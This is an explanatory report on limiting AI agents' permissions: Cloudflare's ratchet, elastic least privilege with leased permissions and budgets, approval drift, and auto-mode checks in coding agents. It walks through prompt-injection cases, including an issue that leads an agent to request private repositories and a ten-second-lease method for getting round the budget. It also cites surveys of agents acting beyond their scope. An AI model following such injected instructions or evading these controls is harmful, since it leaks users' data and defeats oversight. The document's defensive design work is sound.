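Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network and a platform for building agents, proposed a stricter design in August 2026. Under the model described by Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a task can lose permissions while it runs but never gain any. People write a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, software combines the template with the authority of the user and of the agent service, then applies the rules of whoever controls the data:

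task ceiling = template ∩ user's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ data owners' rules

A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can then remove permissions after particular events, such as reading confidential data. If Hₜ is what the agent holds after event t, then

Hₜ₊₁ ⊆ Hₜ ⊆ task ceiling

An MCP step-up can't add authority to the running task either. Broader access requires a new task, which starts in a separate environment so that confidential data doesn't carry over unnoticed.

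Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that checks a company's accounts every night.

1. The agent starts with permission to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team. Its ceiling lasts ten minutes.
2. It requests the report. The software recognises the report as confidential and holds it back while it closes the connections to the processor and its support desk.
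3. Once every part of the system has confirmed the change, the agent receives the report and reads the ledgers.
4. A note in one ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the software refuses.
5. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and some totals, with no free text in which to hide account details.

This resembles Noyan's check on permissions in use but takes better account of the order of events. A rule that refused the second half of a forbidden pair could have stopped the agent from reading the ledgers after it contacted the processor. The ratchet allows the read and closes the outside connection, because a leak can only happen if the agent sends something after reading the data.

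The restriction blocks a useful action even in Silverlock's example. The support desk handles exceptions, but an agent that discovers one in the report can no longer contact the desk, so someone has to authorise a new task. Silverlock acknowledges that broad rules will block harmless actions too, but gives no figures on how often. The design also can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through a connection that bypasses the checks.

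Templates suit repetitive work, such as nightly accounts. When requests vary, as TechCorp's do, a person or a program has to choose a template for each one, which again requires predicting permissions.

Cloudflare's model also uses records of past tasks to propose changes to templates. If a permission goes unused over many successful runs, the software proposes removing it. If tasks often fail when the same permission is refused, and both the task's definition and the data's owner support the request, it proposes adding the permission. A person decides whether to approve each change, and approved changes apply only to future tasks. Unlike Noyan's revision of the ceilings, this process can find permissions to remove as well as to add. Silverlock warns against treating repeated refusals as proof of a need, because an attacker can keep attempting a forbidden action until it looks routine.

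## Elastic least privilege: leased permissions with a budget

Noyan's classifier and Cloudflare's templates set an agent's maximum permissions before its task starts. If that maximum is too low, the task fails or a person has to step in. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege as an alternative. An agent starts with a small baseline and leases further permissions, which expire at a set time unless renewed. Each lease draws on a budget that refills gradually, and the agent sees how much of the budget a permission would use before deciding whether to request it.

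The agent's owner sets the permission ceiling, which the proposal calls the "envelope". The proposal uses "ceiling" to mean a list of permission combinations that an agent must never hold.

Elastic least privilege is so far only a design, and Parkinson and colleagues have not tested it on agents. They chose its numbers for illustration and produced their examples with a short simulation.

### Charging for access

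The idea of using a risk budget to control access is more than two decades old. In December 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, said the US system for classifying secrets was too rigid. According to Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004), the panel wanted officials to decide how much risk the country could accept, then share information up to that level instead of trying to minimise risk.

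JASON would have measured the risk of each transaction in tokens. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. A paper copy would require more tokens, because the panel considered showing someone a document once on a secure terminal "inherently less risky" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2004). Employees who needed more tokens would ask a manager.

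In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) suggested that employees buy and sell such tokens in a market. They expected the objection that nobody can price the risk of an access accurately, and answered that every access rule already rests on a guess about risk and that a fixed supply of tokens at least limits the total risk. That is true, but the limit is measured in tokens, so if accesses are priced too low, the same number of tokens can allow much more damage than the organisation meant to accept.

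The closest forerunner of elastic least privilege comes from work on hospitals, where refusing a doctor access to a record can harm a patient. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of Norwegian hospitals in which 17% of record accesses went through an override, too many for anyone to audit. The paper's system lets staff use permissions that their roles lack, but charges more for these than for ordinary permissions.

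The price of a task also depends on which role a person uses. In one example, a task costs 10 units through a role that permits only that task and 11.5 through a broader role whose tasks total 25 units, so staff have a reason to use the narrower role. If a rule requires two tasks to be done by different people, the price of holding both can be infinite. The budget also limits what a dishonest employee can do, since even someone with access to a whole database can copy only as many records as their budget covers.

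Salim and colleagues had not tested this on staff, and wondered whether people would avoid access they needed or rush to use up their budget before it expired. There is some evidence that a budget can change people's behaviour. In *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, Liu, Wang and Camp asked 40 students to find screensavers online and gave one of two groups a budget of risk points. Visiting a risky website used up 10 to 20 points. The researchers report that the budget was very effective at discouraging careless choices.

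The design behind that experiment rewards people for unspent points and penalises them for running out. An AI agent doesn't earn bonuses or fear audits, so Parkinson and colleagues have a separate program enforce the budget, whether or not the agent tries to save points.

### How an agent gets and loses a lease

This program, the issuer, hands out the credentials that the agent's tools use. A request goes through these steps:

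1. The agent asks for a permission and says how long it wants it. In the example settings, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
2. The issuer refuses if the permission lies outside the ceiling or would complete a forbidden combination. No amount of budget changes this.
3. The issuer works out what all the agent's leases would then cost per minute, and checks that the budget could pay for ten minutes at that rate without refilling.
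4. If it could, the issuer provides a short-lived credential. If not, it refers the request to the owner, who can add credit that the agent may spend only on the approved permissions in that task.
5. The issuer withdraws the permission when the lease ends or the agent returns it. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every leased permission at once.

Only the owner can raise the ceiling, and the organisation's security team sets the forbidden combinations. The owner can also add a permission to the agent's baseline if the agent keeps leasing it. Ordinary requests that fit within the budget need no approval. Within those limits, the agent can activate any permission under its ceiling, much as a Linux program can activate any capability in its permitted set, except that each lease uses some of the budget.

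Services such as GitHub would keep their own access checks. GitHub can already issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. To end a 20-minute lease on time, the issuer would have to revoke the token early or pass the agent's requests through an intermediary.

### The price of a permission

Suppose an agent holds n leased permissions. Their total cost in budget units per minute, ρ, is

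ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ)

Here wᵢ is the power of the i-th permission, hᵢ is an amount added for repeated requests, and s is a multiplier that grows as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Baseline permissions use none of the budget.

Power reflects what an operation can change. Reading has a power of 1, writing has 3, and administering, which means changing settings or other people's access, has 9. Reading a secret file has the same power as reading a public one, because the multiplier s accounts for sensitive data.

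The surcharge depends on the agent's earlier requests, including refused ones. If it made them m₁, m₂ and so on minutes before the new request, then

h = 1 + 0.25 × (2^(−m₁/30) + 2^(−m₂/30) + …)

So each earlier request adds up to 0.25, and the addition halves every 30 minutes. The issuer fixes h when it grants the lease.

To calculate s, the issuer tracks three properties. U means that the agent has been exposed to untrusted input, S that it has had access to sensitive data, and X that it has had a way to send data out or change something. Holding all three is a forbidden combination, much like Willison's "lethal trifecta". If the session has k of the three properties, then

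s = 1 / (1 − k/3)

This gives 1 for no properties, 1.5 for one and 3 for two. With three, the formula would divide by zero, but the issuer refuses the request before calculating a price. An organisation can also define other forbidden combinations, and the closest one then determines s.

Because s multiplies the whole sum, one new permission can make every lease the agent already holds use more units. The number of units used depends on everything the agent holds, so it can't save units by assembling a dangerous set of permissions one small request at a time.

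### Fixing a build for 93 units

In the example, a user maintains a public GitHub repository (A), contributes to another (D), and owns 48 private ones. The coding agent's baseline lets it read issues on A and D. Strangers can write those issues, so every session starts with property U and a multiplier of 1.5. The budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

At minute 40 the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. The agent leases permission to read the code, which costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it has found the fault and asks for permission to write. Writing to a public repository adds property X, so s rises to 3. The earlier request also adds a small surcharge to the new lease:

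h = 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30) ≈ 1.218

Reading and writing together now use 3 × (1 + 1.218 × 3) ≈ 14 units a minute. The agent finishes after another six minutes and returns both permissions.

| Plan | Cost per minute | Minutes | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read first | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Then read and write | about 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Total for this plan | | 12 | 93 |
| Read and write from the start, for 20 minutes | 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 | 20 | 240 |

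The second plan has no surcharge because the agent requests both permissions at once. It uses more units mostly because the agent holds the permissions too long. If the agent took both at the start but returned them after 12 minutes, it would use 144 units. Returning them early therefore accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, and waiting to ask for write access accounts for the other 51.

The budget covers either plan, with 460 units left even after the expensive one, so it doesn't force the agent to choose the cheaper plan. The agent has to take account of the prices it sees.

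### An injected agent asks for private code

At minute 90 the user asks for a summary of the issues in D. As in the GitHub demonstration by Invariant Labs, one issue contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent follows them, and from minute 92 it requests read access to one private repository every minute.

The issuer grants the first eight requests. Private code adds property S, so s is 3, and the surcharge rises from 1.16 on the first lease to 2.97 on the eighth. The leases together use 3.5 units a minute after the first grant and 49.3 after the eighth. By minute 100 the budget has fallen to about 450 units. With a ninth repository, ten minutes of access would require almost 590, so the issuer refers the request to the owner.

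The issuer adds the agent's next 21 requests to the same notice, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during what was supposed to be a summary of issues. That should look much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts. In the simulation, the owner doesn't answer. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws all eight leases, which the agent has held for 11 to 18 minutes each.

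At minute 96 the agent asked to open a pull request on D, where anyone could have read the code. The issuer refused because this would have added X to a session that already had U and S. The budget was still nearly full and played no part in the refusal, because it limited only how many private repositories the agent held and for how long.

The attack also leaves the user with an empty budget, which takes two hours to refill fully. For a while, the burst of requests also makes legitimate work use more of the budget. An attacker could drain the budget just to stop an agent from working, though an empty budget during a simple task would also alert the owner.

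### Why properties outlast permissions

At minute 125 the agent tries again to open a pull request. It no longer has access to any private repository, but the issuer still refuses because the code the agent read earlier may remain in the model's context. Withdrawing the permission does not remove that code. If the issuer checked only current permissions, an agent could read private code, return the permission and then publish what it had read.

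Properties therefore stay attached to a session until it ends and the system discards the agent's context. The agent can't get rid of them by starting a new session, because the issuer creates a session only when the owner starts a task. Helper agents inherit the session's properties and share its budget.

The rule counts only permissions the agent has held during the session, so it avoids the needless blocking that Noyan found when applying bans to whole ceilings. Cloudflare's ratchet also depends on what has happened during the task.

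The rule still blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository at the user's request. Starting a new session wouldn't help, because the agent would have to read the same code again. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner could approve an exception for one action, or a trusted process could clean the material before passing it to another session.

The rule also depends on accurate labels and a complete reset. If someone wrongly labels a tool as having no outside connection, the issuer may allow the forbidden combination. If the agent saves private code to a memory file that survives the session, a later session could publish it. The rule can't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated program.

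### The limit on exposure

The budget does guarantee a limit on how much extra authority an agent can hold over time. For each lease, multiply the permission's power by the number of minutes the agent held it, then add the results. Call this total E. In any period of m minutes,

E ≤ b + r × m + Δ

where b is the budget at the start, r is the refill per minute, and Δ is any extra credit that the owner approves during the period. The limit holds because s and h are never below 1. Each minute of holding a permission with power 1 therefore costs at least one unit, and the agent can't spend more than it has.

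For the 18 minutes of the attack, the limit is 600 + 5 × 18 = 690. The eight repositories came to only about 116 because the multiplier and surcharges raised the charge for each minute far above the minimum.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- Every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer, including tools and the credentials inside them.
- The baseline contains no forbidden combination.
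- The labels for properties such as U, S and X are correct.
- Credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can revoke them early within a known delay. The agent may exceed the limit by whatever it holds during that delay.

Parkinson and colleagues consider the first assumption the most demanding. PocketOS's agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. An issuer that didn't know about the token would not have counted the deletion against the agent's budget.

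Even if all four assumptions hold, the formula limits exposure rather than harm, and an agent that leaks data within seconds uses very little of its budget. Suppose the injected agent still requested access to one private repository a minute but gave up each after ten seconds, which is long enough to copy a small one. By the 48th repository, the surcharge would have reached about 8, but the agent would have used only about 125 units, while the budget refilled by up to 240. It could read all 48 private repositories without running short of budget or triggering a notice to the owner. It still couldn't publish them through GitHub, but it could leak them by any route outside the issuer's control.

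With a minimum charge for each lease, this attack would use more of the budget. Charging for each access, as JASON and Salim et al. did, penalises someone who copies many records quickly. Elastic least privilege instead charges for time, so an agent uses up its budget by keeping permissions it doesn't need. An issuer could charge for both accesses and time.

Another option is to charge for what an action does. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives all of an organisation's agents one shared budget and charges it for the loss likely to remain after any recovery from each action. The paper simulates 50 purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company prepared to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, checks on individual orders let the company exceed its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on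 average. The shared budget kept every run within the limit but let through only 14% of the orders in the rush.

Charging by effect would count a ten-second leak in full, provided someone had priced it correctly in advance. An order with a known value is easier to price than private code. Mohammadi also found that real losses could exceed the budget when prices were wrong or when one event caused many losses at once.

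### Would agents respond to the prices?

The most novel part of elastic least privilege is showing agents the cost of their permissions. For each tool it is considering, the agent sees how much the required permission would add to the current cost. It also sees the cost of its unused permissions and can return them. When the issuer refuses a request, it gives the reason and suggests a lower-cost alternative if there is one.

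*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a similar display that shows an agent at each step how many tool calls it has used and how many remain, so that the model can adjust its plans without extra training. However, a budget of tool calls doesn't distinguish a read-only query from an administrator command. Results from ToolPrivBench are less encouraging. Labelling tools with their privilege mainly delayed most models' switch to more privileged ones, although the models faced no penalty for ignoring the labels.

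Agents could also leave tasks unfinished to save units. Prices can help an attacker, because a high price may reveal which repositories contain sensitive data. Showing broad price bands instead of exact figures might reduce that risk, but would make it harder for the agent to compare its options.

Parkinson and colleagues propose testing agents under four conditions: no information about privilege, an instruction to prefer weaker permissions, visible prices without a budget, and visible prices with an enforced budget. Comparing the last two would show whether information alone changes an agent's choices. If it doesn't, the issuer can still enforce the leases, budget and forbidden combinations, because enforcement doesn't depend on the agent considering prices.

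## How approvals in organisations widen the ceiling

All of these designs enforce limits that someone in an organisation has approved. These limits tend to widen through approval drift, in which an organisation gradually approves more without ever deciding to accept the total. Security engineers call the result privilege creep, meaning that people and programs collect more permissions than their work requires. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) explains that this happens because granting a new permission is easier than revoking an old one.

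Suppose an online retailer sets up a coding agent to repair failing tests for its website. Lena, who leads the web team, owns the agent. The agent needs to read test results and change code in one repository. At this company, each approval adds a permission to the agent's ceiling and switches that permission on.

| Month | What happens | Effect on the agent's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| January | Lena requests access for the agent | It can change code in all 12 of the team's repositories |
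| January | An administrator copies a senior developer's role to save time | It can also release code to the live website and read the customer database |
| March | The website fails on a Saturday | It can restart the live servers, supposedly just for the weekend |
| June | The agent's access comes up for renewal | Lena extends all of it for a year |
| September | Lena leaves the company | Her manager, Omar, becomes the owner |
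| December | Omar does the yearly review | He keeps everything |

The agent still only repairs tests in one repository. Each approval had a reason, but nobody ever considered the whole set.

### Requests that ask for too much

Lena asked for 12 repositories because she might need the others later, and a second request could take weeks. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* describes the same practice in cloud services, which request every permission they might ever use so that they don't have to request more later.

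The administrator copied a developer's role because it was sure to include everything the agent needed. Agents often get their first permissions this way. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, most agents lack distinct identities and inherit existing permissions.

*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* found that when administrators fixed wrongly denied access, they introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of cases. Many misunderstood the cause and tried changes until one worked. A change found this way may allow far more access than the request required.

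Better error messages help administrators avoid granting too much access. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, gave 32 administrators six real cases of refused access. More informative logs reduced the number of insecure fixes from 27 to 1.

### Exceptions, renewals and owners who leave

The permission to restart servers had no end date, so someone had to remember to remove it. People complain within minutes when they lack a permission, but an unneeded one bothers nobody until something goes wrong. Noyan's revision of department ceilings had the same bias, because only missing permissions showed up as violations.

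Organisations may intend to tighten an agent's access later. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says they put this off until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". They find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and they don't want to disrupt a workflow that already works.

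Lena faced the same choice in June. Extending every permission would keep the agent working, but if she removed one it turned out to need, her team would notice and blame her. Renewal is supposed to be a fresh decision, but is easy to treat as a formality.

After Lena left, nobody knew that the server permission was for one weekend in March. Many agents have no clear owner even before anyone leaves. In a 2026 survey released through Business Wire, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

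### What a yearly review can catch

In December, Omar receives a list of 300 permissions held by his staff and their agents and has to mark each one "keep" or "remove". One permission lets the agent release code to the website, but he doesn't know whether it ever has.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, by Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, reports that reviewers revoke few permissions in reviews like this, and attributes this to the poor usability of the process. Baumer and colleagues also asked ten experts what share of authorisations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. That is the opinion of a small group, but it suggests that specialists expect reviewers to find a lot to remove.

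Usability is only part of the problem. Based on interviews, *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) identified scale, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases as difficulties. It concluded that reviewers need to know about each user's job and their current and past access rights. Omar has a rough idea of what his staff do all day, but much less knowledge of what the agent does.

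Agents could be easier to review than people in one respect, because software can log every tool they call. The company could show Omar that the agent completed 900 tasks this year and never released any code. He would then have a good reason to remove its permission to release code.

### Prompts that people approve by habit

Omar reviews the agent once a year, but developers may approve its actions many times a day. Coding agents often ask for approval before running a command, which protects the company only if someone reads the prompt.

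Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure, so the increase may not mean that users have become less careful.

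A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently object to some actions when the agent presents them as a plan.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real developers may be more careful. But the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

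Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were extremely broad, with 5% of users allowing any command and another 43% allowing any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The rules stay in a settings file, so they also cover later tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

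### What replaced prompting

Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, in which a separate model decides whether an action may go ahead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March, and in August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

Claude Code still allows some actions without this check, such as reading files and editing code inside the project. For most other actions, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so a persuasive excuse or an injected instruction can't reach it through them.

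Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Both tests come from Anthropic, the vendor, but they suggest that automatic checks are safer than prompts that people approve by habit. Anthropic says the system does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

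The misses resemble approval drift on a small scale. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat approval of one action as covering a similar action later.

Auto mode also leaves old approvals in place. It ignores the broadest saved rules while it is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. However, by default it blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings, so the agent has less opportunity to raise its ceiling.

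### How much access goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues' figure of 1% for used permissions comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), based on more than 500 risk assessments. The figure covers identities, meaning the accounts of both people and programs.

Two other findings in the report help explain the low figure. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half were "super admins" with access to everything. Microsoft counted over 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms, so an administrator who used 400 of them would be using only about 1%.

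Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) states that 2% of 51,000 permissions were used. That total was 22% higher than in 2022. Each new permission automatically raises the ceiling for super admins, as it does for AWS policies with wildcards.

Dark Reading reports a figure of 5.3% from Permiso, another security company. These companies sell products that address the problem, and their percentages count a harmless permission the same as a dangerous one. The figures are good evidence that surplus access is very common, but they don't measure how much damage it could do.

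*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) found that 99.8% of the GitHub workflows it studied had too much access. A workflow is a series of automated steps, such as building and testing a program after each change. The study covered 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories, and nearly all could write to their repository as well as read it.

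Some of these workflows probably needed write access. The sample left out repositories whose workflows neither changed the repository nor used GitHub's API, so it favoured workflows that had a reason to write. The 99.8% figure is therefore better evidence of how many workflows had write access than of how many had it unnecessarily.

Most of that access came from GitHub's default setting, which gave workflows write access unless someone changed it. Its competitor GitLab did not do this for its own repositories. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organisations. This reduces new surplus access, but existing organisations kept their settings, so someone still has to remove the surplus there. When GitHub later released a tool for finding the minimum permissions, it said that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't require.

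### Surveys of companies that use agents

Several 2026 surveys suggest that companies are repeating this pattern with AI agents. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) compiled one much-quoted survey report for Cequence, which sells controls for agents. Cequence says EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

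Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents to the access they needed. About 30% of agent pilots had stalled or ended, and many of those agents had credentials that nobody removed.

*Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026) reports that 29% of organisations suffered a measurable impact and another 36% caught a near miss before any damage occurred, so the 65% in the headline is less alarming than it first appears.

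*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 53% of surveyed organisations had had agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey. Zorz reports a separate survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. This second survey is the most direct evidence that ceilings are rising, although some of the companies may have made the change deliberately.

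These surveys record what managers believe, and managers without a reliable list of their agents (47% in EMA's survey) can only guess which permissions those agents hold. The sponsors also benefit from alarming answers. Even so, the gap between confidence and practice in EMA's survey is hard to dismiss, because the same respondents supplied both figures.

### An illustrative model of accumulation

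A simple model shows why the rate of removal matters so much. Suppose approvals add a permissions to an agent's ceiling each quarter, and the company removes a share r of those already there. If N is the current total, the next quarter's total is

(1 − r) × N + a

The total stops growing when removals equal additions, so that r × N = a. It therefore settles at

N = a/r

The table uses invented numbers. The agent starts with nothing and gains six permissions a quarter.

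| Share removed each quarter | Total after 1 year | Total after 5 years | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 22 | 77 | 120 |
| None | 24 | 120 | It never settles |

After one year, the totals are so close that Omar could hardly tell from his first review which policy the company follows. After five years, the agent has more than twice as many permissions with 5% removed as with 20%. The scopes that MCP clients accumulate follow the pattern in the bottom row, at least until the client or user starts over.

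Halving the number of additions has the same effect on the eventual total as doubling the share removed. The model treats all permissions alike, but a company that removed 20% at random would soon break something. The model also doesn't measure risk, since 30 permissions that include access to the customer database may be riskier than 120 that don't.

### A stronger model under the same ceiling

A ceiling can become riskier even if nobody adds a permission. Suppose in January the retailer evaluates its agent with a model that can repair simple tests but loses track during longer tasks. In October, it switches to a stronger model. The list of permissions stays the same, so the change doesn't trigger a new approval.

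The new model may be able to do much more with that list. It might find a flaw in the release system, notice a password in an old log file, or combine several harmless steps into something harmful. Its effective authority has grown because it can use access that the old model couldn't. It may also work longer between human checks. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave newer models built for long tasks running for hours.

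A stronger model can also be safer, as GPT-6 Astra was in the OpenAI test described earlier, so the retailer can't tell from a model's general ability whether its old approval still makes sense.

A company could reasonably record which model each approval covers and repeat a short set of tests before switching models. A full review for every new model release would probably become another form that people sign without reading. The company could instead re-examine only the most dangerous permissions, such as releasing code and reading customer data.

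### Permissions that combine across agents

Separate approvals can also add up across agents. Suppose the retailer has a support agent that reads customers' messages and writes tickets for the web team. The coding agent reads those tickets and changes code. One manager approved the support agent because it can't touch the website, and another approved the coding agent because it never talks to customers. Together, the two agents give a stranger a way to change the website's code, because a prompt injection in a customer's message could pass through a ticket to the coding agent.

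*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such routes. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. An agent's reach then includes the permissions of every agent that can be found by following the arrows from it. The method also singles out agents that can approve other agents' access, even if they can't use that access themselves.

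To keep the map manageable, the method includes only arrows whose score reaches a threshold that the company chooses. The score depends on how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with 0 for the whole company, 1 for a department and 2 for a team. F ranges from 1 to 2, depending on how sensitive the resources are. An arrow's score is the largest distance between the relevant permissions of the two agents.

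For the support agent's tickets and the web team's code, D is 0, so the distance is at least 0.5. For two repositories in the same team, D is 2 and the distance is at most about 0.06. With a threshold of 0.1, the map would include the route from support to the website but leave out a pair of agents that work only within the web team.

That would be a mistake if one of the pair wrote code and the other released it. Parisel acknowledges that the distance doesn't measure how severe an operation is, and leaves interactions over a shared resource to other controls. The arrows also show only possible influence. The map is therefore most useful for choosing which combinations people should examine.

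### Expiry and removal after disuse

The most direct remedy is to make every approval expire unless someone renews it. The weekend permission in March would then have ended on Monday without anyone having to remember it. Expiry works less well for long approvals, because owners can renew them without thinking, as Lena did.

Granting permissions only when a task needs them doesn't remove the need for expiry. *CreepScope* (2026) compared several ways of granting permissions on the same 12 agent workflows. Three of them never withdrew a permission. One granted everything at the start, another granted only what the task would need, and the third granted each permission when the agent needed it. The study counted one unit for each step a permission stayed on after its last use, and all three averaged 13 units per workflow. Granting everything at the start added about 91 more units for permissions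 the workflow never needed.

A company can also remove permissions that an agent hasn't used for some time. Parkinson and colleagues would have the system propose these removals from the agent's baseline. In the retailer's case, it would propose removing access to the customer database, which the agent never used.

But disuse is a poor reason to remove a permission needed in emergencies. If the company removed the agent's permission to restart servers because it had gone unused for 90 days, the agent couldn't help when the website next failed. The problem is more serious in hospitals. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes "break-glass" access, which lets staff override normal restrictions in an emergency, as a recognised clinical requirement.

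The retailer could keep the emergency permission under the ceiling but switched off, like an eligible role, until a person activates it during an outage. It would also need an alert for each activation. Those alerts would be of little use if emergency access were common, as overrides were in the Norwegian hospitals discussed earlier.

For ordinary work, the waiting period should be longer than the longest normal gap between uses. A 90-day rule would break a job that runs once a year. Very strict rules can also encourage people to find workarounds. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, warns that security decision-makers often don't see access control problems or their consequences.

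### Reviewing the total

Expiry and disuse rules deal with permissions one at a time, so they can leave a dangerous combination in place if the agent uses every part of it. To catch this, Omar would have to ask whether he would approve the agent's whole set of permissions today, for its current tasks. He is more likely to notice the problem this way than by reviewing 300 separate lines, because an agent that repairs tests has no obvious reason to both read customer data and release code.

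Reviewing the total takes longer, so the company might reserve it for agents that can reach sensitive data or change live systems. Omar should also get his information from logs and other records that the agent can't edit. Parkinson and colleagues recommend the same for owners who decide on individual requests.

### When frequent use leads to a permanent grant

Under elastic least privilege, if an agent leased the same permission in at least θ of its last n tasks, the system prompts the owner to consider adding it to the baseline. With θ = 8 and n = 10, for example, the system would prompt the owner if the retailer's agent had leased access to a second repository in eight of its last ten tasks.

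The rule reduces repeated requests and requires an owner to decide, instead of letting access grow unnoticed. The agent would hold the permission all the time, but this does not change the ceiling because the agent could already lease it.

The main objection is that frequent use of a permission doesn't show that permanent access is safe. An agent may need to release code in most of its tasks, but permanent access would also let it release code while it reads a stranger's bug report. Frequent use doesn't always show need either, since a log of the unnecessary switches to powerful tools in ToolPrivBench would look like steady demand.

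Parkinson and colleagues accept that using a permission doesn't show it is safe. Their system would check each proposal against the forbidden combinations and a separate policy on permanent access. That policy could rule out holding a permission permanently even if holding it for a few minutes is acceptable. They also warn that a series of reasonable additions can still produce too much access. Omar could agree to a permanent grant for the second repository but keep releases on short leases, however often the agent asks for them.
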